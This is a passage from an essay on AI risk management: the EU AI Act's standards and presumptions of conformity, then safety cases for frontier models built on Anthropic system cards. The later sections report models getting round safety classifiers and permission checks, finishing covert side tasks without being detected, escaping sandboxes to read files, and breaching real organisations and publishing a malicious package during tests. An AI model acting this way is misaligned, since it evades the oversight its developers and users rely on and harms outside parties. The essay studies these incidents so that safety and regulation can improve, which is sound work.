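3. Evaluate any further risks that show up in data collected after release.
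4. Adopt measures against the risks from the first step.

The risk that remains after these measures must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Judging the whole system is useful because many small risks can add up. Providers should first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control what they cannot remove, and finally inform and, where appropriate, train the organisations that use the system. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) describes much the same order in ISO 12100, the general standard for safe machinery.

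The law contains no figure for acceptable risk. Providers set their own thresholds, but they must do so before testing, because the law requires them to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system sorts emergency calls, and its provider decides that it may miss at most 1 in 1,000 life-threatening ones. In tests it misses 1 in 2,000 such calls from fluent speakers of the local language, and 1 in 100 from other callers, who make 5% of the calls. The overall rate is

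$$0.95 \times 0.0005 + 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.000975,$$

so the system passes, although it is twenty times as likely to miss an emergency when the caller is not fluent. If the provider lists "misunderstands callers who are not fluent" as a separate hazard, it has to judge the rate of 1 in 100 by itself. If it lists only "misses an emergency", it may never notice the difference. Article 9 does tell providers to consider vulnerable groups, which should prompt the longer list.

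The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this lets a provider leave out a serious risk because none of these measures would reduce it, even though the provider could still decide not to sell the system. Westinghouse's proposal to stop refining estimates for events that would destroy any reactor has a similar weakness.

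*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) analyses the 2021 draft and describes Article 9 as a backup to the other requirements, on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. The drafters assumed that some risks would remain after providers had met those requirements, so Article 9 requires providers to look for the remaining risks and reduce them. On this reading, a provider must still assess risks after complying with the other requirements, whereas an American reactor owner could stop once the plant met the Standard Review Plan.

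### What the authorities presume

The relevant standards are "harmonised" standards, which the European Commission requests and recognised European standards bodies draft. For AI, two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, work through a joint committee. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it assesses each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity depends on that reference.

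Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*). A standard on record-keeping therefore creates no presumption that a system meets the accuracy requirements. Each harmonised standard will have an annex matching its clauses to the legal requirements, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so a reviewer can check which requirements a claim of compliance covers.

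The authorities presume only that the system meets the law, not that it is safe. Article 9 blurs this distinction by making acceptable residual risk a legal requirement. If the European Commission cites a risk-management standard that covers all of Article 9, the authorities will presume that a provider's judgement of residual risk satisfies the law whenever the provider follows the standard's procedure, so the residual-risk backup will also rest on compliance. This may not happen, because the Commission lists Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 as the subjects of its 2025 request for standards, but not Article 9. The omission may be a mistake, since Schuett reports that risk management was part of the original task.

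Compliance can also determine whether an independent reviewer checks a product before sale. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, preserves this option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This condition prevents a manufacturer from using an old lift or toy standard to avoid outside review of the AI. A manufacturer that meets the condition may still undergo no independent review, much as reactor owners who met the Plan had less to report.

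A high-risk system can comply with the Act and still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. If a national authority evaluates a compliant system and finds such a risk, the European Commission's *Article 82* requires the authority to make the company remove it. The company must then correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. The authority's government informs the other EU countries and the Commission, which decides whether the measure was justified.

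This power is broad because the authority does not have to find a breach of any standard. It does need evidence that the system is dangerous, and much of that evidence may come from people the system has already harmed. A provider that learns of such a risk must also investigate and inform the authorities. Compliance therefore helps a company bring a product to market but doesn't guarantee that the product can stay there.

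### The precedent in medical devices

Makers of medical devices have worked with a similar combination for over twenty years. Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for these devices, the manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It estimates the risk of each hazardous situation, reduces it where necessary and judges what remains, then judges the device's overall residual risk. If a risk fails the criteria and the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it further, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit. Article 9 of the AI Act does not explicitly include a step for weighing risk against benefit.

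IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, lets manufacturers skip part of this work. How much depends on what the standard contains for the hazard:

- **A requirement with a specific acceptance criterion.** If the device meets it, the manufacturer may presume that the residual risk is acceptable, unless there is objective evidence to the contrary.
- **A requirement without an acceptance criterion.** The manufacturer has to set a criterion through its own risk management and show that the device meets it.
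- **A named hazard without a technical requirement.** The manufacturer has to investigate the hazard and manage any risk itself.

Leakage current is an example of a hazard with a criterion. Small currents can escape from a device and pass through the patient. For parts suitable for direct contact with the heart, the basic limit is 10 microamperes in normal use and 50 when one protection has failed, which anyone with the right instrument can measure. The standard's annex gives a reason for the 10-microampere limit. A current of that size applied through a small area inside the heart has about a 1 in 500 chance of causing a fatal heart rhythm or stopping the heart from pumping. However, the current does not usually take this path, and touching the heart with an instrument can disturb its rhythm even with no current.

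So the committee that wrote the standard published its defence of the premise that meeting the limit makes the risk acceptable. A manufacturer can also use that defence to recognise evidence against the premise. For example, an electrode much thinner than those in the original studies would concentrate the current on a smaller area of the heart. A device with that electrode could pass the test at 10 microamperes and still be more dangerous than the committee had assumed.

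An auditor applying a standard for an AI provider's management system can check that the provider has assigned responsibilities, written test procedures, kept records and reviewed complaints. But if one provider of emergency-call software allows 1 missed emergency in 1,000 and another allows 1 in 100, both could pass the audit, because the standard doesn't limit how often the product may fail.

Such a standard has no acceptance criterion for the product, so under the medical rule it would not justify any presumption about residual risk. I think AI safety cases should adopt the same rule. It would still allow presumptions about narrow tasks. For example, a standards committee could set a maximum rate at which a face-recognition system confuses two people, specify the test images, and explain why that rate is low enough for a use such as controlling entry to a factory. It is much harder to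 imagine a single acceptable figure for unfairness in hiring.

The medical precedent also relies on more than measurable limits. For software in medical equipment, IEC 60601-1 relies largely on a prescribed development process. Manufacturers therefore face the same problem as the designers of reactor protection systems, because careful development doesn't establish a failure rate.

### Late standards and postponed duties

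The high-risk duties were originally due to begin in August 2026, and a year later for AI in products that already had their own safety laws. With the July 2026 amendment, the European Union postponed them to:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

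The main reasons were that standards and guidance were late and that countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline for the harmonised standards in April 2025 and a second in August of that year, according to *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*, a report in the Cypriot newspaper Politis on a European Parliament briefing of October 2026. A harmonised standard on quality management appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development. That standard creates a presumption of conformity only if the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and Politis does not report whether the Commission has done so.

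Even if this standard is cited, it might not give a presumption of conformity with the duty to have a quality management system. Article 40 grants the presumption for Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but that duty is in Section 3. In July 2026 the legislators added a paragraph to Article 40 that refers to a presumption for both sections, so they seem to think it covers Section 3 too, but they did not change the sentence that creates it.

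By late November 2026 the postponed dates still stood. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards, so companies should not plan for another extension. If the standards are late again, providers will have to demonstrate conformity without the presumption. As a fallback, the European Commission's *Article 41* allows the Commission to write "common specifications" under certain conditions. Companies can also use international standards on AI risk management, but Schuett points out that these do not carry the presumption.

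Many older systems will be exempt from the new duties. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without further certification unless the design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. The exemption avoids a rush of certification, but it means a system sold in 2029 may never have been shown to meet the Act's requirements, either through a standard or by direct argument.

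### Arguments for and against presumptions

The arguments for presuming conformity are mainly legal certainty and lower costs. A small company cannot easily predict how an authority will interpret vague terms such as "acceptable" risk and "appropriate" accuracy. A standard sets out what the company should do and what records to keep. In the July 2026 amendment, the European Union expects new standards for products that fall under several laws to reduce legal uncertainty and repeated testing, and to lower costs, particularly for small companies. Its legislators also want countries to apply the law consistently. Inspectors in Portugal and Finland are more likely to treat the same product alike if they start from the same clauses.

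Europe has used this approach in product safety since 1985, with legislators leaving technical details to standards. Becker and colleagues counted 529 entries on the list of harmonised standards for machinery. Many machinery standards cover one type of machine in detail, which gives a designer much more guidance than a general rule about safe design.

One argument against presumptions is that the standards may have gaps. In 2021 Becker and colleagues found that IEC 61508 did not consider the particular properties of AI systems, including those that learn. A newer international report on trustworthy AI referred designers of safety-critical functions to classic protections such as light barriers, which stop a machine when somebody breaks a beam. That advice is sensible where a light barrier is enough, but it does not help a company whose safety function has to recognise a person in a camera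 image. Article 40 limits the legal effect of such gaps, because the presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A provider that has completed a standard's checklist could still wrongly assume that its hazard analysis is complete.

Industry influence is another concern. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards. The group had asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations, and the Commission answered that it held no documents showing them. In response to the complaint, the Commission said that seven of its officials were registered as observers on the drafting committee, that the standards bodies had to report every six months on who took part, and that it would review the finished drafts. By February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed all of them.

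These checks are useful, but they mostly concern whether a standard addresses the law. The Commission accepts that it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal conditions. The inquiry was still open in May 2026, when the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) followed up on the reply. The complaint doesn't prove that any standard is too weak, and a committee without people from AI companies would know less about the systems. But experts from AI companies may be writing the test for their own products, whereas a wind code's committee usually has no stake in whether one village hall passes. Outsiders can judge a lax numerical limit more easily than a procedure that leaves the important decisions to the company.

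Standards are also slow to write and revise, because the committees work by consensus. CEN and CENELEC set up their AI committee in June 2021, more than five years before the quality-management standard appeared. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods, participation and governance. Speed partly conflicted with technical quality, so a faster process might have produced worse standards.

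After the Commission has cited a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object that it does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. TEPCO's regulator had no comparable procedure for the tsunami method. But somebody has to start the EU procedure, and the presumption of conformity probably continues until the Commission acts. Standards for management processes have an advantage here, because a rule to review test results regularly will go out of date more slowly than a particular test.

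### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate duties. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, unless the provider shows otherwise. Exceeding this threshold triggers further analysis, whereas in screening by standards compliance, meeting a measurable limit can end the analysis of a hazard.

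For these duties, independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and then assessed as adequate. A provider can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but its legal effect is weaker than that of a harmonised standard:

| What the provider relies on | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| Harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers |
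| Common specifications from the Commission | Presumption of conformity for the duties they cover |
| Code of practice assessed as adequate | A way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
| The provider's own method | The provider must show that it is adequate |

The European Union confirmed in the July 2026 amendment that codes of practice grant no presumption of conformity. This may make little practical difference while the Commission considers the code adequate, since it would be odd to fine a company for following it faithfully. But if a signatory's model turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would not have to rebut a presumption first. Legal 500 notes that the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

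The code asks much more about acceptable risk than Article 9 does. Providers must always consider four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. For each of these, the provider has to:

1. Define measurable risk tiers, based at least on what the model can do, including one tier that the model has not reached.
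2. Explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and justify that method.
3. Apply the tiers with a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about the risk, the tests and the protective measures.
4. Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to take steps such as adding protections, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risks again.

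The second step is the most valuable because the provider has to defend a premise that standards-based screening usually leaves unstated. To follow the code, a provider that places a model below its tier for cyberattacks must also argue that a model below that tier poses an acceptable risk. That argument can be difficult because a capability tier describes what the model could help someone do, but not how often anyone will do it.

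The code lets each developer set its own risk tiers and acceptable level of risk, so two developers can follow it and accept different risks. It also allows less testing for a model if the developer shows that it is at least as safe as an earlier model that qualifies as a safe reference, much as a railway company can compare a new train with a proven one. This saves work on small updates. Some earlier models qualify if they were on the market before the code appeared and the developer knows them well and has no reason to think their risks unacceptable. However, a few years without a known catastrophe is weak evidence about rare and severe harms.

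## Frontier AI models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. The EU's code of practice lets developers of these models choose their own risk tiers, and some already had rules of this kind. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), every frontier AI company has published a safety framework. These frameworks define capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do, and set out the protections the company will apply.

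Companies report the results in a "system card" published with each model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A system card isn't formally a safety case, but it contains much of that explanation.

### How one developer closes its hazards

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The main hazards in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model can be sorted by the reason for accepting them:

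| Hazard | Reason for accepting it | Closest method |
|---|---|---|
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Capability below the threshold | "Cannot occur" |
| AI greatly speeding up AI research | Capability below the threshold, with no sustained doubling of the pace | "Cannot occur", supported by a measurement |
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Required safeguards in place | Standards compliance |
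| Cyberattacks | Safeguards in place, no critical way round them found, no sign of novel attack capabilities | Mostly standards compliance |
| Catastrophe caused by a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend | Overall risk judged low | Quantified risk, without the numbers |
| Harmful answers, and agents hijacked by hidden instructions | Measured results broadly similar to an earlier model's, or better | Comparison with a reference system |

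**Capability below a threshold.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged that the next model in the series, Opus 5.5, did not cross the threshold, partly because it shared several weaknesses with Claude Mythos 5.1, which had also not crossed it.

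This is like screening out tsunamis for a plant in the middle of a continent, but the evidence is weaker. Anyone can measure the distance to the sea, whereas developers have to infer a missing capability from failed tests. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, call this an inability argument and set out what it requires:

1. A "red team", whose members think like attackers, lists ways that people or the model could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted it.
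2. The team designs safe "proxy tasks" that the model could do if it were capable of carrying out those plans.
3. The model fails the tasks even after extra training on them.
4. That training would have revealed the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will not gain the ability while it is in use.
6. The red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as real attackers, or the model itself, would be.

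The fourth step is especially hard to defend. Clymer and colleagues say researchers do not yet understand well when such training brings out a hidden ability. They recommend building in a margin of safety, for example by showing that the model also fails easier versions of the task. This would help detect a cliff edge, but the margin at CB-2 may be narrow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company holds its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty", and Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in these tests.

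A test can also become too easy. If a model passes nearly every task, the test cannot show that it lacks the capability. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the autonomy tests no longer distinguish between models, so Anthropic relies on its general impression.

In a test on covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic considered the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people. In a bounding analysis, an analyst with an inconclusive result would assume that the model had crossed the threshold.

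**Required safeguards.** Anthropic makes this pessimistic assumption for known weapons. A model crosses the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic found it difficult to say whether Opus 5 had crossed the threshold, so it treated the model as if it had, and did the same for Opus 5.5. The protections for Opus 5 included:

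- classifiers, which are programs that check exchanges for dangerous content in real time
- checks on who may have an exemption from the classifiers
- rewards for people who report weaknesses
- ways to respond quickly to jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round the safeguards
- security against theft of the model.

Anthropic adds that once the right protections are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed the threshold. This is reasonable if the protections are strong enough for any model that might have crossed it. Anthropic has met its own requirement, but it considers the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons "low but still not negligible", so the hazard still needs attention. An American reactor owner could not have screened out a flood described that way, because screening was for risks small enough to ignore.

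For cyberattacks, the case for release relies even more heavily on safeguards outside the model, because Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from coding and computer-use agents at the lowest rate of the models compared in tests without the additional safeguards used in production. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that one safeguard sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8.

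Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model getting round safety classifiers and permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Ten million responses could still include nearly a thousand such cases. The misbehaviour was mild, and the company says it was aimed at finishing the user's task. The rate includes only behaviour that the monitors caught, and Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. The company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

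For catastrophic misalignment there is no rate to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering several models, argues through numbered claims instead. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Together these resemble a risk calculation:

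$$P(\text{misaligned}) \times P(\text{harm not prevented} \mid \text{misaligned}).$$

Suppose one reader takes the phrases to mean 5% and 60%, and another 0.1% and 80%. The first gets 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%, and the second gets 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.02%. Both readings fit the words, but the first result is a hundred times the second. Both calculations pessimistically assume that a misaligned model would always try to cause a catastrophe. The numbered claims are still useful because a critic can say which one is wrong.

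### The developer as author of the standard

Anthropic wrote these thresholds, chose the safeguards and judged whether the model met the requirements. It also ran most of the tests on Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Unlike a company that meets a building code, it can therefore change the requirement as well as the product.

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, changed the description of the CB-2 threshold. According to Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, the old wording covered a model that could "significantly help threat actors", while the new wording covers only a model that could replace scarce human experts. He calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross. He also argues that expertise is only one of many obstacles to making a weapon, so a model could be dangerous by lowering several others.

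In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Under the old wording, the same finding might well have counted as crossing it.

Developers shouldn't have to keep a bad definition, and expertise may be the main obstacle. But when a company changes a threshold, it should report its next few models against both the old and new versions. Readers could then tell whether a model passed because it was less capable than they feared or because the threshold had changed.

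Outside testing gives limited protection against this problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. It tested the model on five tasks over ten business days under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR states that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any Anthropic threshold, and that its summary does not assess whether the model is aligned. Anthropic correctly describes the external findings as consistent with its own, but they are not an independent assessor's approval.

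The new laws still leave developers to set their own thresholds. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU code, but the company's own Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also draws on emerging standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI but does not limit how often its products may fail.

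### Each model measured against the last

System cards rely heavily on comparisons between models. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may skip expensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people, for a model that doesn't advance the frontier of capability. It gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

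These comparisons save work, but small differences can accumulate. If each model posed 10% more risk than the one before, the eighth successor would pose more than twice the risk of the original, since 1.1⁸ is about 2.1. European railway companies have to count earlier small changes for this reason. An AI developer could address this accumulation by comparing every new model with a fixed earlier model as well as with its immediate predecessor.

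Anthropic restricts direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, whereas anyone can use Opus 5.5. Years of safe use of Mythos would therefore be little evidence of how the public would use an equally capable model. Mowshowitz also worries that a company could withhold a dangerous model and then use its existence to justify fewer precautions for a slightly weaker one. He doesn't think Anthropic did this with Opus 4.8.

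### A bounding estimate for misuse

For misuse, a developer could try the kind of calculation that reactor owners use. Consider the risk that someone uses a publicly available model to help make a known weapon and causes a catastrophe:

$$\text{risk per year} = N \times s \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of serious attempts per year that use the model, $s$ is the probability that the safeguards fail during an attempt, and $h$ is the probability that an attempt then ends in catastrophe.

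All the numbers in this example are invented. With 20 attempts per year, a 2% chance that the safeguards fail, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe after that, the risk is

$$20 \times 0.02 \times 0.001 = 0.0004 \text{ per year},$$

or once in 2,500 years. As an illustration of an acceptable limit, Clymer and colleagues mention a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during the period of deployment. The result would meet that limit for one year of deployment, but it is 400 times the American screening criterion for core damage.

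The evidence for the inputs varies greatly:

| Input | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Suspicious accounts, police and intelligence reports | Nobody can count attempts that went unnoticed |
| Safeguard failure | Red teams, reward schemes, tests of classifiers | Testers may differ from determined attackers |
| Probability of catastrophe | Expert judgement, trials of how much the model helps people | No safe test covers the whole process |

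Safeguard failure has the best evidence because developers can test safeguards repeatedly. But if 300 independent attempts all fail, developers can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5, but readers can't estimate a failure probability from that result without knowing how hard the testers tried and how closely they resembled attackers.

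The word "attempt" also hides an assumption. If 2% is the chance of getting past the safeguards with one request, someone who makes 50 independent requests succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

The risk is then about 1.3% per year, 13 times the 0.1% limit. Banning suspicious accounts should stop many people before their fiftieth request, so the company needs to estimate the failure probability for a whole campaign, with bans included.

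Failures can also affect many attackers at once. Suppose somebody publishes a jailbreak that works every time, and the developer takes 18 days, or about 5% of the year, to fix it. The average failure probability rises from 2% to

$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.069,$$

and the risk rises to about 0.0014 per year, which exceeds the limit. It would be higher still if attackers waited for such an opportunity. A fast response can therefore matter as much as a strong classifier, which supports Anthropic's inclusion of rapid response among its protections.

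The probability of catastrophe is the hardest input to defend. An analyst who doesn't know it could assume the worst, as reactor owners often do, and set $h$ to 1. This gives 0.4 catastrophes per year, which is obviously too high, and the analyst can't close the hazard with it. To justify any lower figure, the analyst would have to make an argument about the obstacles that remain after the model has helped.

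Some harm would happen even without the model. If an attempt had a 0.8 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe without the model's help and 1 in 1,000 with it, the model would account for only a fifth of the estimated risk. This is a fair way to judge one model's effect. But if every developer compares its model with those already available, the total risk can grow without any of them appearing responsible.

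The formula is more useful for working out what $h$ would have to be to meet the risk limit. With 20 attempts and a 2% failure rate, the 0.1% limit requires $h$ to be below 1 in 400. The calculation cannot justify screening out the hazard with the evidence available, but it shows what someone has to believe to accept the risk. Experts can discuss whether that is plausible, and developers can see how much improving the safeguards would help.

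### Tests that reached real organisations

The estimate assumes that the safeguards in the safety case are the ones in use. Some of Anthropic's tests in 2026 did not meet this condition. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported that three Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, in incidents dating back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Mythos 5 also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

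Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July. Six days earlier, it had assessed the overall risk from misalignment as "very low" in the system card for Opus 5. It raised this to "low" in the September card for Mythos 5.1, saying the incidents had made it less certain. The company deserves credit for changing its assessment, but readers of the earlier card couldn't have known that some tests had been connected to real systems.

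A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that should stop a model from affecting anything outside it. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists sandboxing during training and tests among the measures that block harmful actions. To rely on it, a developer needs evidence that the sandbox is strong and that staff have set it up correctly every time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correctly configured sandbox fails in 1 in 1,000 tests, but staff make a serious mistake in 2% of tests, which leaves the model unconfined. The probability of failure is

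$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.021,$$

about 21 times the figure for the sandbox alone. Making the sandbox ten times stronger would hardly change the total.

Salem's leaking door seals and the reactors that did not match their own tornado design had the same problem. For a sandbox, the equivalent of walking round the plant would be trying to reach an outside address from inside it before the model starts and after any change to the setup. This test takes little effort and would catch some configuration mistakes, although it wouldn't find every route out.

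A correctly configured sandbox can still have a weakness. During outside testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a vulnerability to read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. With Opus 5.5, the company introduced an open-source sandbox that security teams can audit. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the company's alignment tests now include scenarios based on real incidents. These tests help show how a model behaves when something goes wrong, but staff still have to check the sandbox separately.

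### Hard standards and risk cases

A rule that requires a check before every test is what Clymer and colleagues call a hard standard. They want regulators to turn their guidelines for judging safety cases into hard standards where possible, because clear requirements are more objective and make developers more accountable. In one of their examples, from aviation, a navigation system must estimate an aircraft's position to within 10 nautical miles with a specified reliability.

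They also want each standard to state the safety argument behind it. Their example is a 2023 Anthropic rule that required extra security if a model could survive and copy itself on the internet. The argument is that a system is probably safe if it cannot copy itself, or if the company has secured it against theft and monitors its actions well enough. Writing this out makes a gap visible, because a model that can't copy itself might still help someone make a weapon.

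Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York object to parts of this plan in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They say that hard standards are rigid, while a safety case should change throughout a system's life. Turning its arguments into fixed rules would take away each company's flexibility to argue for its own system.

This objection is strong against a fixed list of dangerous capabilities, which could be out of date within months, but weaker against a narrow rule about something engineers understand, such as isolating a test network. Feakins and colleagues partly accept this. They compare developers' safety levels with the integrity levels used for software, and would like industry standards for the hazards within each level. However, Anthropic's thresholds lack the ranges of failure probabilities that IEC 61508 attaches to its integrity levels.

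Clymer and colleagues also recommend a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. The regulator would read it alongside the developer's safety case before deciding. They recommend this because safety case authors are known to leave out inconvenient dangers, and reviewers to miss the omissions.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. But even if a ministry has good reasons not to replace safety cases, it may still benefit from a second document written by a critic, particularly when the developer has written both the standard and the safety case.

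A risk case for Opus 5.5 could start with Anthropic's own findings, such as the model's low refusal rate for malicious requests, the change in the CB-2 threshold and the tests that reached real companies. All of this is public, but a reader currently has to collect it from several documents.

### Finding the hazards

A standard or a risk calculation can only address hazards someone has identified. Feakins and colleagues argue that work on AI safety cases often starts too late, with tests of a finished model. In established safety engineering, analysts first define the system and its setting, then identify hazards and reduce their risks from early design until the system goes out of use. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions made during its development, and bird-strike tests provide only part of the evidence for its safety.

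For a frontier model, this would mean asking what the training data contain and how training methods might encourage deception. Feakins and colleagues suggest keeping a record for each hazard. For chemical and biological weapons, the developer might record that the training data contain relevant knowledge, which is hard to remove completely. The developer would train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further protections because that training is imperfect, and name someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

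Feakins and colleagues also question where the list of hazards should end. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe by its size, with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples. But a fault may first appear in a harmless setting. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal during a small office task becomes a hazard only when it could cause damage on that scale. It is sensible to record the fault earlier, since a developer that waits for the damage to reach the threshold loses the chance to fix it while that is still easy.

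Mylius found no description of a systematic method for identifying hazards in the frameworks he examined. Developers mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. These can produce good ideas, but they give little assurance that the list is complete. He recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method used in aviation, railways and other industries. It has four stages:

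1. Decide which losses are unacceptable and which conditions could lead to them.
2. Map the people, programs and organisations that control the system, and the instructions and information that pass between them.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause those unsafe actions.

In the third stage, analysts ask what happens if an action is missing, wrong or badly timed, or lasts too long or not long enough. For closing a test network, they would ask what happens if staff forget to close it, leave one address open, close it after the model has started, or reopen it too early. Analysts don't need to predict what the model will do to ask these questions.

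STPA also covers interactions between parts that each work as intended, like the train doors and the lock that shared a speed sensor. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. STPA does not estimate how often a loss will happen, so a developer would still need evidence about the risk of each hazard on the longer list.

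Even a careful initial search cannot find every hazard. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers design an aircraft system to a specification, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training it. New instructions, extra training or better surrounding software can also change what the model does. If a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may update the model without notice, so that the company's safety case no longer describes the system in use.

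Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, connected to continuing tests. They include separate patterns for discoveries made during evaluation, updated models, decisions based on thresholds, and comparisons where no correct answer is available. Such comparisons need care because, for example, an AI system that assesses bids for government contracts might be no worse than the staff who did it before, but nobody may ever have shown that the staff's error rate was acceptable.

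Nuclear operators are supposed to look for new hazard information every year. That is far too slow for frontier models, since Anthropic published system cards on 24 July, 1 September and 22 September 2026. A better trigger for a review would be an event, such as an unexpected capability, a new jailbreak or an incident at another company.

### How much risk to accept

Clymer and colleagues recommend lower probability limits for more severe outcomes. They reproduce an aviation table with five levels each of probability and severity, in which the most serious combinations are unacceptable. A developer could use the same layout for outcomes ranging from tens of deaths to the loss of human control over AI, but someone would still have to choose the limits.

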